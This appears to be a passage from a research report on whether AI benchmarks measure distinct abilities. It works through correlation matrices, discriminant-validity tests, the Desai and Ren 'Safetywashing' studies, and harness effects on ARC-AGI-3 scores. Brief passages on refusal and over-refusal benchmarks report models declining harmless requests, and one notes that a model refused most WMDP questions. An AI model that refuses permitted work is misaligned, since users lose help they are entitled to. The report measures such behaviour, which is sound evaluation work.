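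Defective questions are harder to identify. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, collected 20 answers per question from each of six models and flagged questions on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they flagged 48% to 58% of questions, depending on which six models they used. On MATH they flagged 4% to 8%. Some flagged questions had faulty content or scoring, but the flag rate also depends on the models. On GSM8K, the grade-school maths benchmark, it was 3.8% with one family of models and 28.1% with a mixed group. Hu and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to inspect a question.

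Deleting every question that breaks the expected order would make a benchmark look as if it measured one ability, even if it didn't. An evaluator should therefore delete a question only after finding an actual fault, such as a wrong answer key.

### Contamination and missing scores

Models may also have seen the questions during training, which can raise or lower the correlations between benchmarks. In the earlier example of two benchmarks that correlate at 0.30, if half the models, regardless of ability, had trained on the questions from both and gained one standard deviation on each, the correlation would rise to (0.30 + 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.44. If they had trained on the questions from only one, it would fall slightly, to 0.27. Contamination can therefore look like a shared ability or weaken the evidence for a real one.

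Freshly written or private questions are the best check on scores. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) introduces ArxivRollBench, a set of private tests that its developers regenerate periodically. Some versions rank models similarly to Chatbot Arena, which uses users' votes, with a Spearman correlation of up to 0.70. This agreement supports the new tests, but votes also reflect style, and including models of widely differing ability could produce much of the correlation. Private questions don't necessarily stay useful for longer than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues found similar saturation in public and private benchmarks, but they had only four private ones and could have missed a large difference.

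Missing scores are seldom missing at random. Kearns lists selective reporting among the main distortions of benchmark results, and Akhtar and colleagues found that many leaderboards omit new models or use different set-ups. Suppose one model scores 90 on an easy benchmark and 40 on a hard one, while a weaker model scores 80 on the easy benchmark and has no result for the hard one. Averaging the available scores puts the weaker model ahead, by 80 to 65. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports simulations of this problem in which item response theory (IRT) models, which account for question difficulty, recover the true order better than simple averages. However, the simulated data came from the same kind of IRT model, which favours that method.

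When some models lack scores on some benchmarks, each correlation in the table may be based on a different set of models. The correlation between two maths benchmarks might include 200 models of all ages, while the one between maths and geography includes only 40 recent models. The difference between the two correlations would then partly reflect the different ranges of ability in the two sets. The evaluator should run the missing tests where possible. Otherwise, the comparison should use only models with scores on every benchmark involved, and the evaluator should note which models this excludes.

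### Released models are not a random sample

A confidence interval normally describes how an estimate would vary if researchers drew more random samples from the same population. Psychologists can name that population, such as 12-year-olds in one country. Researchers can't draw language models at random from a fixed population, because developers decide which models to build and release, and next year's models may work differently. A critic could therefore say that confidence intervals for correlations across models are meaningless.

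Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, also point out that AI studies usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions than human testing does, and that the models' abilities may be skewed or fall into clusters. They simulated 18,000 conditions based on real benchmarks and found that the estimation methods able to handle large benchmarks could rank models unreliably when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

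An evaluator can avoid the objection by making claims only about the models tested. If a company tests all 12 models it is considering, it only has to account for noise in the scores, because it isn't generalizing to a wider population. But most people want a suite that will also work for models that don't exist yet.

The interval can also measure how fragile a correlation is. Resampling by family shows how much the correlation would change with a different mix of the same families, which is useful even if nobody sampled them at random. It can't show what would happen with a new kind of model, as the early reasoning models demonstrated, or reveal a biased selection. In Sha and Zhao's subset of 188 models, MATH and MuSR had a correlation of −0.64, with a 95% interval of −0.71 to −0.54, but their correlation across the whole leaderboard was about 0.50.

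The critic is right about the literal meaning of the intervals, but a correlation can still be credible if it also holds within groups of models that differ in known ways. On the same leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found that BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in 14 subjects) correlated at 0.96 overall, and at 0.88 or higher in all seven subgroups they checked, which were defined by family, size or openness. To prepare for this kind of check, an evaluator can state the rule for including models next to the claim, name the subgroups in advance, and repeat the check on models released after the study.

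## Building and reading the correlation matrix

The evaluator can put the correlations between every pair of benchmarks into one table. Some benchmarks may correlate because they share a format, scoring rule or set-up rather than an ability, which psychologists call a *method effect*. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, showed how to arrange the correlations so that method effects are visible.

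The names of the two criteria come from this paper, although people sometimes credit them to Cronbach and Meehl. *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) traces the term "discriminant validity" to Campbell and Fiske but the idea to much earlier work. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices correlated at 0.63. He thought this was unreasonably high and took it as a sign that the raters' overall impression of a teacher had affected both ratings.

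### Four kinds of correlation

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait, which is what the test is meant to measure, and a method, which is how it produces scores. A study needs at least two traits and at least two methods to separate the effects of trait and method.

The invented matrix below covers maths and coding, each tested by multiple choice (MC) and by free response (FR), where the model writes its own answer. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

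| | Maths MC | Coding MC | Maths FR | Coding FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths MC | (0.90) | | | |
| Coding MC | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Maths FR | 0.70 | 0.45 | (0.90) | |
| Coding FR | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.50 | (0.90) |

Campbell and Fiske's names for the four kinds of entry are precise but hard to remember, so the rest of this report uses the plainer names in the left-hand column.

| Entry | What the two measures share | Campbell and Fiske's name | Values |
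|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subject and format | Monotrait-monomethod | 0.90 |
| Same-subject | Subject only | Monotrait-heteromethod | 0.70, 0.65 |
| Same-format | Format only | Heterotrait-monomethod | 0.75, 0.50 |
| Mixed | Neither | Heterotrait-heteromethod | 0.45, 0.45 |

Campbell and Fiske place reliability and convergent validity on one scale, with reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait and convergent validity as agreement between very different ones. Two multiple-choice maths benchmarks, one with four answer options and the other with ten, are so alike that a high correlation between them is closer to evidence of reliability than of convergent validity. Multiple-choice and free-response formats differ more, though they still have a lot in common.

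### Reading the invented matrix

For convergent validity, the same-subject correlations should be clearly above zero and large enough to justify further investigation. The correlations of 0.70 for maths and 0.65 for coding meet both criteria.

The easiest discriminant test is that two maths benchmarks in different formats should correlate more strongly than a maths benchmark and a coding benchmark in different formats. Campbell and Fiske thought this requirement almost too obvious to state, but found that published tests often failed it. The invented suite passes, since its correlations for the same ability in different formats, 0.70 and 0.65, are both well above the 0.45 for different abilities in different formats.

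A harder test is whether benchmarks that share a subject correlate more strongly than benchmarks that share a format. The two multiple-choice benchmarks fail this test because they correlate at 0.75, above both same-subject correlations (0.70 for maths and 0.65 for coding). A model's multiple-choice maths score therefore predicts its multiple-choice coding score better than it predicts its free-response maths score. The two free-response benchmarks pass, since they correlate at only 0.50.

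Campbell and Fiske also want the pattern of correlations among traits to be the same for every method. If maths correlates more strongly with coding than with history in multiple choice, it should also do so in free response. Checking this requires at least three subjects, so we can't do it with the invented matrix.

The comparison seems to have failed because of the answer format. If maths and coding were very similar abilities, all four correlations between them should be high, but three of the four are 0.50 or lower. The correlation between a maths and a coding benchmark is 0.30 higher when both are multiple-choice than when their formats differ, but only 0.05 higher when both are free-response. Perhaps some models are good at eliminating implausible options, or tend to pick a particular letter when unsure. The matrix can't distinguish between these explanations, but it is a reason to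 examine the multiple-choice benchmarks before concluding that maths and coding are one ability.

Unequal noise could produce a similar pattern. If the multiple-choice benchmarks had reliabilities of 0.95 and the free-response ones 0.80, correcting for attenuation would raise the same-subject correlations to 0.80 for maths and 0.75 for coding, and the correlation between the two multiple-choice benchmarks to 0.79. Maths would then barely pass and coding would still fail. The mixed correlations would rise to 0.52, so sharing the multiple-choice format would still add 0.27 to the correlation. Unequal noise would therefore explain some of the failure but very little of the format effect.

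If scores are roughly normal, the difference between correlations of 0.75 and 0.70 would be statistically significant only with more than 500 independent models, whereas about 20 would be enough for the difference between 0.75 and 0.45. A typical study therefore needs far fewer models to detect a large format effect than to determine whether format matters more than subject.

The rest of the matrix can also help explain a near-zero correlation between two benchmarks on the same subject. For example, if a supposed maths benchmark correlates strongly with a coding benchmark in another format, it may be testing coding instead.

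### How real tests did

One of Campbell and Fiske's examples has the same layout. People answered questions about mechanical and electrical facts, with some questions asked in words and others in pictures.

| Correlation | Values |
|---|---|
| Same subject, different format | 0.61 (mechanical), 0.51 (electrical) |
| Same format, different subject | 0.63 (words), 0.64 (pictures) |
| Different subject and format | 0.49, 0.45 |

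The tests converged, and tests of the same subject correlated more strongly than tests that differed in both subject and format, although only narrowly for electrical facts. But for both formats, tests that shared the format correlated more strongly than tests that shared only a subject. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variation in the scores came from a general factor common to all four tests, a little over 21% from the format and a little over 11% from the subject.

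Campbell and Fiske warn against interpreting the 61% as general ability. It might reflect workshop experience, which would teach people about both machines and electricity. It might also reflect the shared test format, since all four tests used multiple choice and the same kind of answer sheet, and some people may have been more motivated or more used to tests. The mixed correlations of 0.45 in the invented matrix are ambiguous for the same reason. Both formats put short written questions to a model, so models that handle written prompts well could score higher on everything. Anyone making the single-capability claim would need to add tasks that differ much more, such as operating a computer over many steps.

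Campbell and Fiske found that published tests rarely met all the criteria, and that method effects were usually larger than trait effects. In one study, officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership on 11 qualities. The two groups' ratings of the same quality correlated more strongly than ratings of different qualities by different groups for only one of the 11. They did not correlate more strongly than ratings of different qualities by the same group for any of them.

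The best results came from a study of trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves on 22 traits and were also rated by teammates and staff. Thirteen of the traits showed clear evidence of validity in all three pairings of raters, although even the best had occasional exceptions. Campbell and Fiske's examples show that measures with plausible names can have much less in common than their names suggest. We can't use the examples to predict how often AI benchmarks will fail, because Campbell and Fiske did not search the literature exhaustively and many of the examples were personality ratings.

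### Reducing the matrix to a number

With 20 benchmarks there are 190 correlations, and comparing them one by one is slow. Researchers often use a summary called the *heterotrait-monotrait ratio* (HTMT). It divides the average correlation between measures of different constructs by the typical correlation between measures of the same construct. For maths and coding, it is

((0.75 + 0.50 + 0.45 + 0.45) / 4) / √(0.70 × 0.65) = 0.5375 / 0.6745 ≈ 0.80

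Under a common rule, two constructs are distinct if the ratio is below 0.85, so the invented suite passes. The ratio doesn't reveal the format problem because it averages the 0.75 with three much lower correlations. If the two formats have nothing in common, the mixed correlations alone give a better estimate of how closely the abilities are related (0.45 / 0.6745 = 0.67). Maths and coding may therefore be distinct abilities, as the rule implies. But an evaluator who then relied on the two multiple-choice benchmarks would be using scores that separate the two abilities poorly.

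Rönkkö and Cho prove that the ratio is an ordinary correlation corrected for attenuation, although its name suggests a close link with Campbell and Fiske's matrix. In the invented data, models' average scores on the two maths benchmarks correlate at 0.64 with their averages on the two coding benchmarks. The Spearman–Brown formula gives these averages reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.79, and 0.64 / √(0.82 × 0.79) is about 0.80, which matches the ratio. This calculation treats any disagreement between formats as random error.

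The correction also assumes that all the measures of a construct reflect it equally well. In one of Rönkkö and Cho's simulations, some measures reflected their construct much better than others, and a true correlation of 0.90 was estimated as 0.99 on average. A revised version, *HTMT2*, is less biased in such cases but works only if all the correlations are positive. It gives 0.78 for the invented matrix, so it does not reveal the format problem either.

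Another popular test, the *Fornell–Larcker rule*, treats two constructs as distinct if each explains, on average, a share of the variance in its own measures that is larger than the squared correlation between the constructs. If the two maths benchmarks reflect mathematical ability equally well, the share for maths is 0.70, and the same reasoning gives 0.65 for coding. The squared correlation is 0.80², or about 0.64, so the suite just passes.

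Rönkkö and Cho show that this rule can give the wrong answer in both directions. In one of their examples, two constructs correlate at only 0.75 but fail because their measures are noisy, which leaves the explained share (0.52) below the squared correlation (0.56). In another, the constructs correlate at 0.91 but pass because their measures are precise, which puts the explained share (0.85) above the squared correlation (0.83). The result depends partly on how noisy the measures are, which is separate from whether the constructs differ. Many researchers also misapply the rule by squaring the correlation between raw scores. For maths and coding, that would give 0.64², or 0.41, and the suite would appear to pass easily.

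Rönkkö and Cho instead recommend a confidence interval for the correlation between the constructs. They estimate the correlation by confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies beforehand which scores reflect which construct. The researcher then checks whether the interval includes values too high to treat the constructs as distinct. For the invented data, if the reliabilities are treated as known, a rough interval around 0.80 runs from 0.58 to 0.96 with 60 independent models and from 0.72 to 0.86 with 400, so even 400 models would not rule out a correlation of 0.85.

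A wide interval calls for caution but does not show that two abilities are the same. In Rönkkö and Cho's simulations with a true correlation of 0.80, the interval reached 0.90 in 79% of samples of 50 people, but in only 7% of samples of 1,000. The statistical model also has to be correct. When some measures reflected both constructs and the model ignored this, estimates of a true correlation of 0.70 averaged between 0.82 and 0.89. Similarly, a model of the invented data that leaves out answer format will give a precise-looking interval around the wrong correlation.

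### Why a fixed cut-off misleads

A single cutoff such as 0.85 can't suit every pair of constructs, because some distinct constructs correlate very strongly. Rönkkö and Cho give the example of biological sex and gender identity, which can correlate above 0.99 in a population although they are different attributes with different causes. Two abilities in language models could correlate just as strongly because developers nearly always train them together. Measuring them separately would still be worthwhile if someone might train a model in only one.

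A low correlation can be equally misleading. Rönkkö and Cho imagine two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below. Both measure temperature, but their readings correlate at only about 0.45, because at any given temperature one of them is stuck at zero. An easy maths benchmark and a very hard one can correlate weakly for the same reason, since strong models all get nearly full marks on the easy one and weak models all get nearly nothing on the hard one.

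A cut-off also turns a question of degree into a yes-or-no answer. Rönkkö and Cho reviewed studies from 2013 to 2016 in three journals of management and applied psychology, and found none that treated discriminant validity as a matter of degree. A suite with a correlation of 0.84 between maths and coding hardly differs from one at 0.86. It is more useful to report the correlation and its interval and explain what they mean for the written claim. The maths claim, for example, required a gap of at least 0.15 between same-subject and same-format correlations, and the multiple-choice benchmarks fall far short of that.

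### A modern version of the matrix

Campbell and Fiske compared correlations by eye, without correcting for noise. Later researchers built factor models that estimate traits and methods together, but the model closest to the original idea often fails to produce a usable solution, even on simulated data designed to fit it. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, propose a simpler approach. They estimate an error-corrected correlation for every pair of trait–method combinations, using several questions for each combination where possible. They then apply Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to those correlations and compute a standard error for each difference.

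They tried this on 18,047 eighth-graders in four countries, measuring each of five traits, including enjoyment and achievement, in mathematics and four sciences. Measures of the same trait in different subjects had an average correlation of 0.43. That was 0.28 higher than the average for different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than the average for different traits in the same subject.

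The achievement scores are the closest parallel to benchmarks. Their correlations across the five subjects ranged from 0.68 to 0.82, and Marsh and colleagues conclude that the scores distinguish poorly between subjects. Each achievement score was a single measure, so the method could not correct these correlations for noise as it did the others. Even so, if children's scores on school tests in biology and physics correlate this strongly, high correlations between science benchmarks should not be surprising.

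Marsh and colleagues also give traits and methods equal status. Students' confidence in maths correlated at 0.51 with their confidence in physics and at 0.35 with how useful they thought maths was. Someone studying confidence would welcome this difference of 0.16 because it shows that confidence is recognisable across subjects, but someone studying attitudes to maths would consider it a failure. Campbell and Fiske had already noted that what one researcher treats as a method, another may treat as a trait.

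The new tests can compare single correlations or averages. In the invented matrix, the same-subject correlations average 0.675 and the same-format ones 0.625, so the suite passes the harder discriminant test on average, but only comparing the correlations separately shows that multiple choice fails it. The main obstacle for AI research is the amount of data required. Marsh and colleagues suggest at least three measures for each trait–method combination and more than 200 test-takers. An evaluator can get the measures by splitting each benchmark into three, but few collections contain 200 independent models.

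### When the benchmarks do not form a grid

Real suites seldom have every subject in every format. Coding benchmarks often run a model's program against tests, while many knowledge benchmarks are multiple choice, so a low correlation between coding and knowledge could come from the difference in subject or in format. Among the invented benchmarks, Maths MC and Coding MC correlate at 0.75, but Maths FR and Coding MC correlate at 0.45. An evaluator who had only one of these pairs could reach opposite conclusions about maths and coding, depending on which pair it was.

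The best solution is to fill the gaps by removing the options from multiple-choice questions that have one checkable answer, or by writing wrong options for free-response questions. The two versions of the test should contain different questions, chosen at random from the same pool. If they share questions, a model that happens to have learned a particular answer gains on both, which raises the same-subject correlation for reasons unrelated to the wider ability.

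If that isn't possible, some comparisons are still informative because format biases them against the claim. Suppose the only law benchmark is multiple choice and correlates at 0.55 with Maths MC, while Maths MC and Maths FR correlate at 0.70. The shared format has probably raised the 0.55, but it is still below 0.70, which is good evidence that the maths benchmarks share something beyond format. The evidence would be much weaker if two multiple-choice maths benchmarks correlated at 0.80 and one of them correlated at 0.45 with a free-response law benchmark, because the law benchmark would differ in both subject and format.

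When every benchmark has the same format, the size of a correlation is hard to interpret because, as Campbell and Fiske point out, overlap between methods raises correlations for the same trait and for different traits. Differences between correlations can still be informative. If two maths benchmarks correlate at 0.85 with each other and at 0.70 with a law benchmark, the gap suggests that they share something they don't share with the law benchmark, provided the format affects all three about equally. We still can't tell how much of the 0.70 comes from the format.

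The second dimension of the grid could also be the language of the questions, the scoring rule, the team that wrote the benchmark, or whether the model can use tools, instead of answer format. The evaluator should choose whichever is most likely to explain the correlations if the claim is wrong, and make the methods as different as possible. According to Campbell and Fiske, agreement between two clearly different methods is enough to show convergence, but a study can only show that a trait differs from the others in its matrix, not from every other trait. Separating maths from geography is therefore a modest result, and a suite that is supposed to measure maths specifically should also include closely related subjects such as physics and coding.

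## Applying the comparison to 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues adapted Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to AI benchmarks. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, appears twice, once scored for accuracy and once for bias.

To group the benchmarks, they took a short phrase describing what the benchmark measures from each benchmark's paper, and put similar phrases under one *assigned concept*. Where HELM, an earlier large benchmark study, already had a category, they used that. The labels are broad. "Reasoning", for example, covers school maths problems, law-school logic puzzles and a task in which the model decides whether two database records describe the same thing.

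They then dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. Of the remaining 48, 17 are for four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and 31 are for seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour).

Four of the eight were saturated, with the best model ahead of the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. The other four had formatting problems. On bAbI, a set of short reading puzzles, the prompt required a one-word answer, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions was a two-step route such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction got no credit on those questions, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

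Desai and colleagues found the formatting problems by comparing their rankings with HELM's on 14 shared benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.25 for the four benchmarks they dropped and 0.74 for the ten they kept. But the two studies had only three models in common, and without ties, two rankings of three models can only correlate at 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The check can catch gross failures, but it is weak evidence that the other rankings are sound. Thirteen of the 14 shared benchmarks measure capabilities, so the check could remove at most one faulty safety benchmark. This may have made the capability benchmarks look slightly more consistent relative to the safety benchmarks.

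The scores are also noisy. The MATH sample, for example, had only 30 questions, so the score of a model whose long-run accuracy is 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Desai and colleagues report correlations without correcting them for this noise.

### One trait or two

For the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, Desai and colleagues also tested whether a single trait predicts a language model's individual answers as well as two separate traits do. They took a pair of benchmarks, randomly removed questions from the longer one until the two were the same length, and hid 20% of the answers. They fitted one IRT model that gives each language model a single trait θ for both benchmarks, and another that gives it a separate θ for each benchmark. They compared how well the two IRT models predicted the hidden answers.

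Suppose a language model's algebra ability is one unit above the difficulty of a typical algebra question, and its geography ability is one unit below that of a typical geography question. With two traits, the predicted chances of success are 73% on the algebra question and 27% on the geography question. With a single trait between the two, both predictions are about 50%, which is much less accurate.

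The measure of accuracy is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows how much adding a second trait raises the AUC, averaged over pairs of benchmarks.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain from a second trait |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
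| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The 95% intervals are very narrow (0.010 to 0.011 for reasoning with knowledge), but they come from resampling only the questions, so they don't measure how much the results would change with different models.

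A second trait can also produce a gain when two benchmarks measure the same construct but one spreads the models out more, because the IRT model gives every question the same slope. This might explain why a second trait adds 0.063 for CALM, a bias benchmark, and the record-matching benchmark, even though the two correlate at 0.57. When the two methods disagree about a pair, Desai and colleagues treat neither result as decisive.

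### Reasoning and knowledge do not separate

The capability benchmarks converge fairly well. Correlations between benchmarks for the same capability concept are on average 0.29 higher than those between benchmarks for the same safety concept.

However, benchmarks for different capability concepts correlate just as strongly. The difference between same-concept and different-concept correlations is 0.00 when summarization, which does separate from the others, is left out. The maths claim required a gap of at least 0.15, and an equivalent claim about reasoning would fail badly. Someone making the single-capability claim would expect this result.

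In the table, a second trait helps less for two knowledge benchmarks (0.002) than for a knowledge and a reasoning benchmark (0.011), so the knowledge benchmarks do have something in common. It helps most for two reasoning benchmarks (0.016), so the failure is mainly among the reasoning benchmarks, perhaps because the "reasoning" label covers such different tasks.

The prompts may also have removed much of what distinguishes a reasoning test from a knowledge test. Models were instructed to reply with only a letter on the law-school puzzles and only the final answer on MATH, so those that normally work through a problem in writing before answering couldn't do so.

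Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not first remove the general factor, the broad ability that may raise scores on every benchmark. This could hide what the reasoning benchmarks have in common. Suppose general ability correlates at 0.90 with each knowledge benchmark but at only 0.70 with each reasoning benchmark. If nothing else connected them, two reasoning benchmarks would correlate at 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, and a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark at 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. If the two reasoning benchmarks actually correlate at 0.60, reasoning appears to fail because 0.60 is below 0.63. Yet 0.60 is also above 0.49, so the reasoning benchmarks share something that general ability doesn't explain. The published averages are compatible with this pattern. The open models in the study also range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, which pushes up correlations between all capability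 benchmarks.

### Safety benchmarks often disagree

Correlations among refusal benchmarks, among bias benchmarks and among safety detection benchmarks vary widely and are often close to zero or negative. A safety concept may have several dimensions, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made.

For example, two bias benchmarks in the study reward different behaviour. One rewards a model for treating groups differently when the context calls for it, while the other penalises any gap between groups in the model's predictions. A model could reasonably do well on the first and badly on the second. An average of the two could still serve as an index, but it wouldn't measure a single attribute called bias.

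The set-up may have added to the disagreement here too. The prompt for the first benchmark told models to answer as if they had never seen anyone's protected characteristics, such as race. A model that obeyed probably could not show that it knows when those characteristics matter.

Refusal and over-refusal are easier to tell apart. Refusal benchmarks contain harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. When both are scored so that higher is better, they correlate at −0.42 on average, and a second trait helps more than for any other pair of concepts. An evaluator needs both, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on refusal.

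It is less clear that they reflect two separate traits. If both scores depended only on general caution, which would raise one and lower the other, the correlation should be near −1 apart from noise, but it is only −0.42. The 0.062 in the table may exaggerate the separation, though, because the one-trait model can't represent an inverse relationship. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores on privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks to get round this, but they don't mention doing so for over-refusal.

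### Safety scores that track capability

A safety benchmark can also fail by correlating too strongly with capability benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked for this using scores from 26 chat models. They standardized the scores on 12 capability benchmarks and found the weighted combination that varied most between models. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variance. They used it as a capability score and calculated its Spearman correlation with each safety benchmark. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

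| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

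Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. A developer could train a bigger model, see its ETHICS score rise and present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call the underlying mistake the *jangle fallacy*, the belief that two measures differ because they have different names. They also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

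Desai and colleagues extend this by asking whether safety benchmarks agree with one another as well as with capability. Their results for ethics match the earlier ones. A second trait adds 0.012 for an ethics benchmark paired with a capability benchmark, the same as for two capability benchmarks. The pattern is weaker across ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour together. Ignoring signs, benchmarks for these concepts correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with those for other safety concepts, but by only 0.04 on average.

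Part of the difficulty is that studies label the same benchmark differently. Ren and colleagues classify TruthfulQA as a safety benchmark, while Desai and colleagues classify it as a knowledge benchmark, so its strong correlation with capability is a warning in the first study and an expected result in the second. Scoring rules can also mix two attributes in one number. WMDP tests knowledge useful for making weapons, and Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, so much of its low score reflects caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

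### Method effects in AI benchmarks

The bias benchmarks come closest to Campbell and Fiske's grid, because several of them report separate scores for gender and race. If they measured gender bias and racial bias as distinct attributes, gender scores from two different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from one benchmark. Instead, scores from the same benchmark correlated more strongly, by a margin of 0.72. Since no correlation can exceed 1, scores for the same type of bias on different benchmarks correlated at 0.28 at most, on average. A developer who improves a model's gender score on one benchmark therefore has little reason to expect a better gender score on another.

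Desai and colleagues also compared answer formats. They ran a regression across all pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension or refusal, predicting each pair's correlation from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. They used a *partial Mantel test*, which allows for the same benchmark appearing in many pairs. With three formats (multiple choice, free response with exact matching, and free response scored by an LLM judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between judge scoring and everything else, it was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept, so shared use of a judge predicted agreement better than a shared concept did.

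This is weaker evidence about judges than it appears, because sorting the benchmarks by whether they use a judge gives nearly the same two groups as sorting them into refusal and capability. Nine of the ten refusal benchmarks use a judge, and none of the ten reasoning and comprehension benchmarks does. The only exception is SGBench-mcq, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, so only the 19 of 190 pairs that include it can separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of what the benchmarks measure.

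SGBench-mcq grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks and not with the other refusal benchmarks, which supports a format effect. But it is only one benchmark, and choosing between two options may be a different skill from declining a request. Desai and colleagues rescored four refusal and over-refusal benchmarks with a second judge model, and the main statistics changed by at most 0.06, so the result doesn't depend on one particular judge. To separate format from concept, they would need reasoning tasks scored by a judge and more refusal tests scored without one.

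Ren and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that the choice of scoring rule matters, because they applied two rules to the same answers. Both rules concern *calibration*, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On the exam questions in MMLU, the root-mean-square calibration error correlated with accuracy at 0.20, while the Brier score correlated with it at 0.96.

This is because the Brier score includes an extra term that depends on accuracy. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the extra term, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets the better score even though the comparison is meant to measure calibration.

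### The same model at 70% and 100%

The software around a model can affect its score as much as the scoring rule does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

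ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference for an earlier model. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, and the adapted version to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Either score can be valid, depending on the claim it is used to support.

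The standard set-up can affect correlations because it lowers some scores much more than others. With the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra gained 36 points at maximum reasoning effort (from 62.7% to 98.6%) and about 80 points at low effort (from 17.5% to 98.0%). Standard scores therefore partly reflect how well a model performs without its earlier reasoning. If several benchmarks in a suite discarded reasoning in the same way, their scores could correlate for that reason alone.

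Mixing scores from different set-ups is worse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, obtained with the adapted set-up, and the 7.8% that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the older model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. An evaluator should record the set-up next to each score and calculate correlations only from scores obtained in comparable ways.

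### The relabelling test

A benchmark may agree better with benchmarks for some other concept than with those that share its label. Desai and colleagues test this in three steps:

1. Average the benchmark's correlations with benchmarks for the suspected concept, ignoring minus signs.
2. Do the same for the other benchmarks that share its current label.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. A positive result favours the suspected concept.

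For example, if a bias benchmark correlates at 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 with three reasoning benchmarks, the average absolute correlation is 0.50. If it correlates at 0.50, −0.30 and 0.25 with three other bias benchmarks, that average is 0.35, and the difference is 0.15. Resampling the model families 5,000 times then gives a confidence interval for the difference.

BBQ-accuracy scored 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23) when tested for reasoning against bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the passage. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasoned badly.

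This explanation is plausible but may not be the main one. BBQ-accuracy averages scores on ambiguous questions like this one with scores on questions whose answer is in the passage. Ren and colleagues analysed the two kinds separately and found that capability correlated at −0.37 with scores on the ambiguous questions and at 0.77 with scores on the others. Their models and scoring may differ from those of Desai and colleagues, but the questions with a stated answer could be producing much of the resemblance to reasoning. Running the relabelling test on each kind separately would show whether they are.

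Scoring could also contribute, because BBQ-accuracy counts correct answers, like most of the reasoning benchmarks, whereas many of the other bias benchmarks measure differences between groups. Whatever the cause, a developer shouldn't rely on BBQ-accuracy alone as evidence about bias. It was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the launch reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

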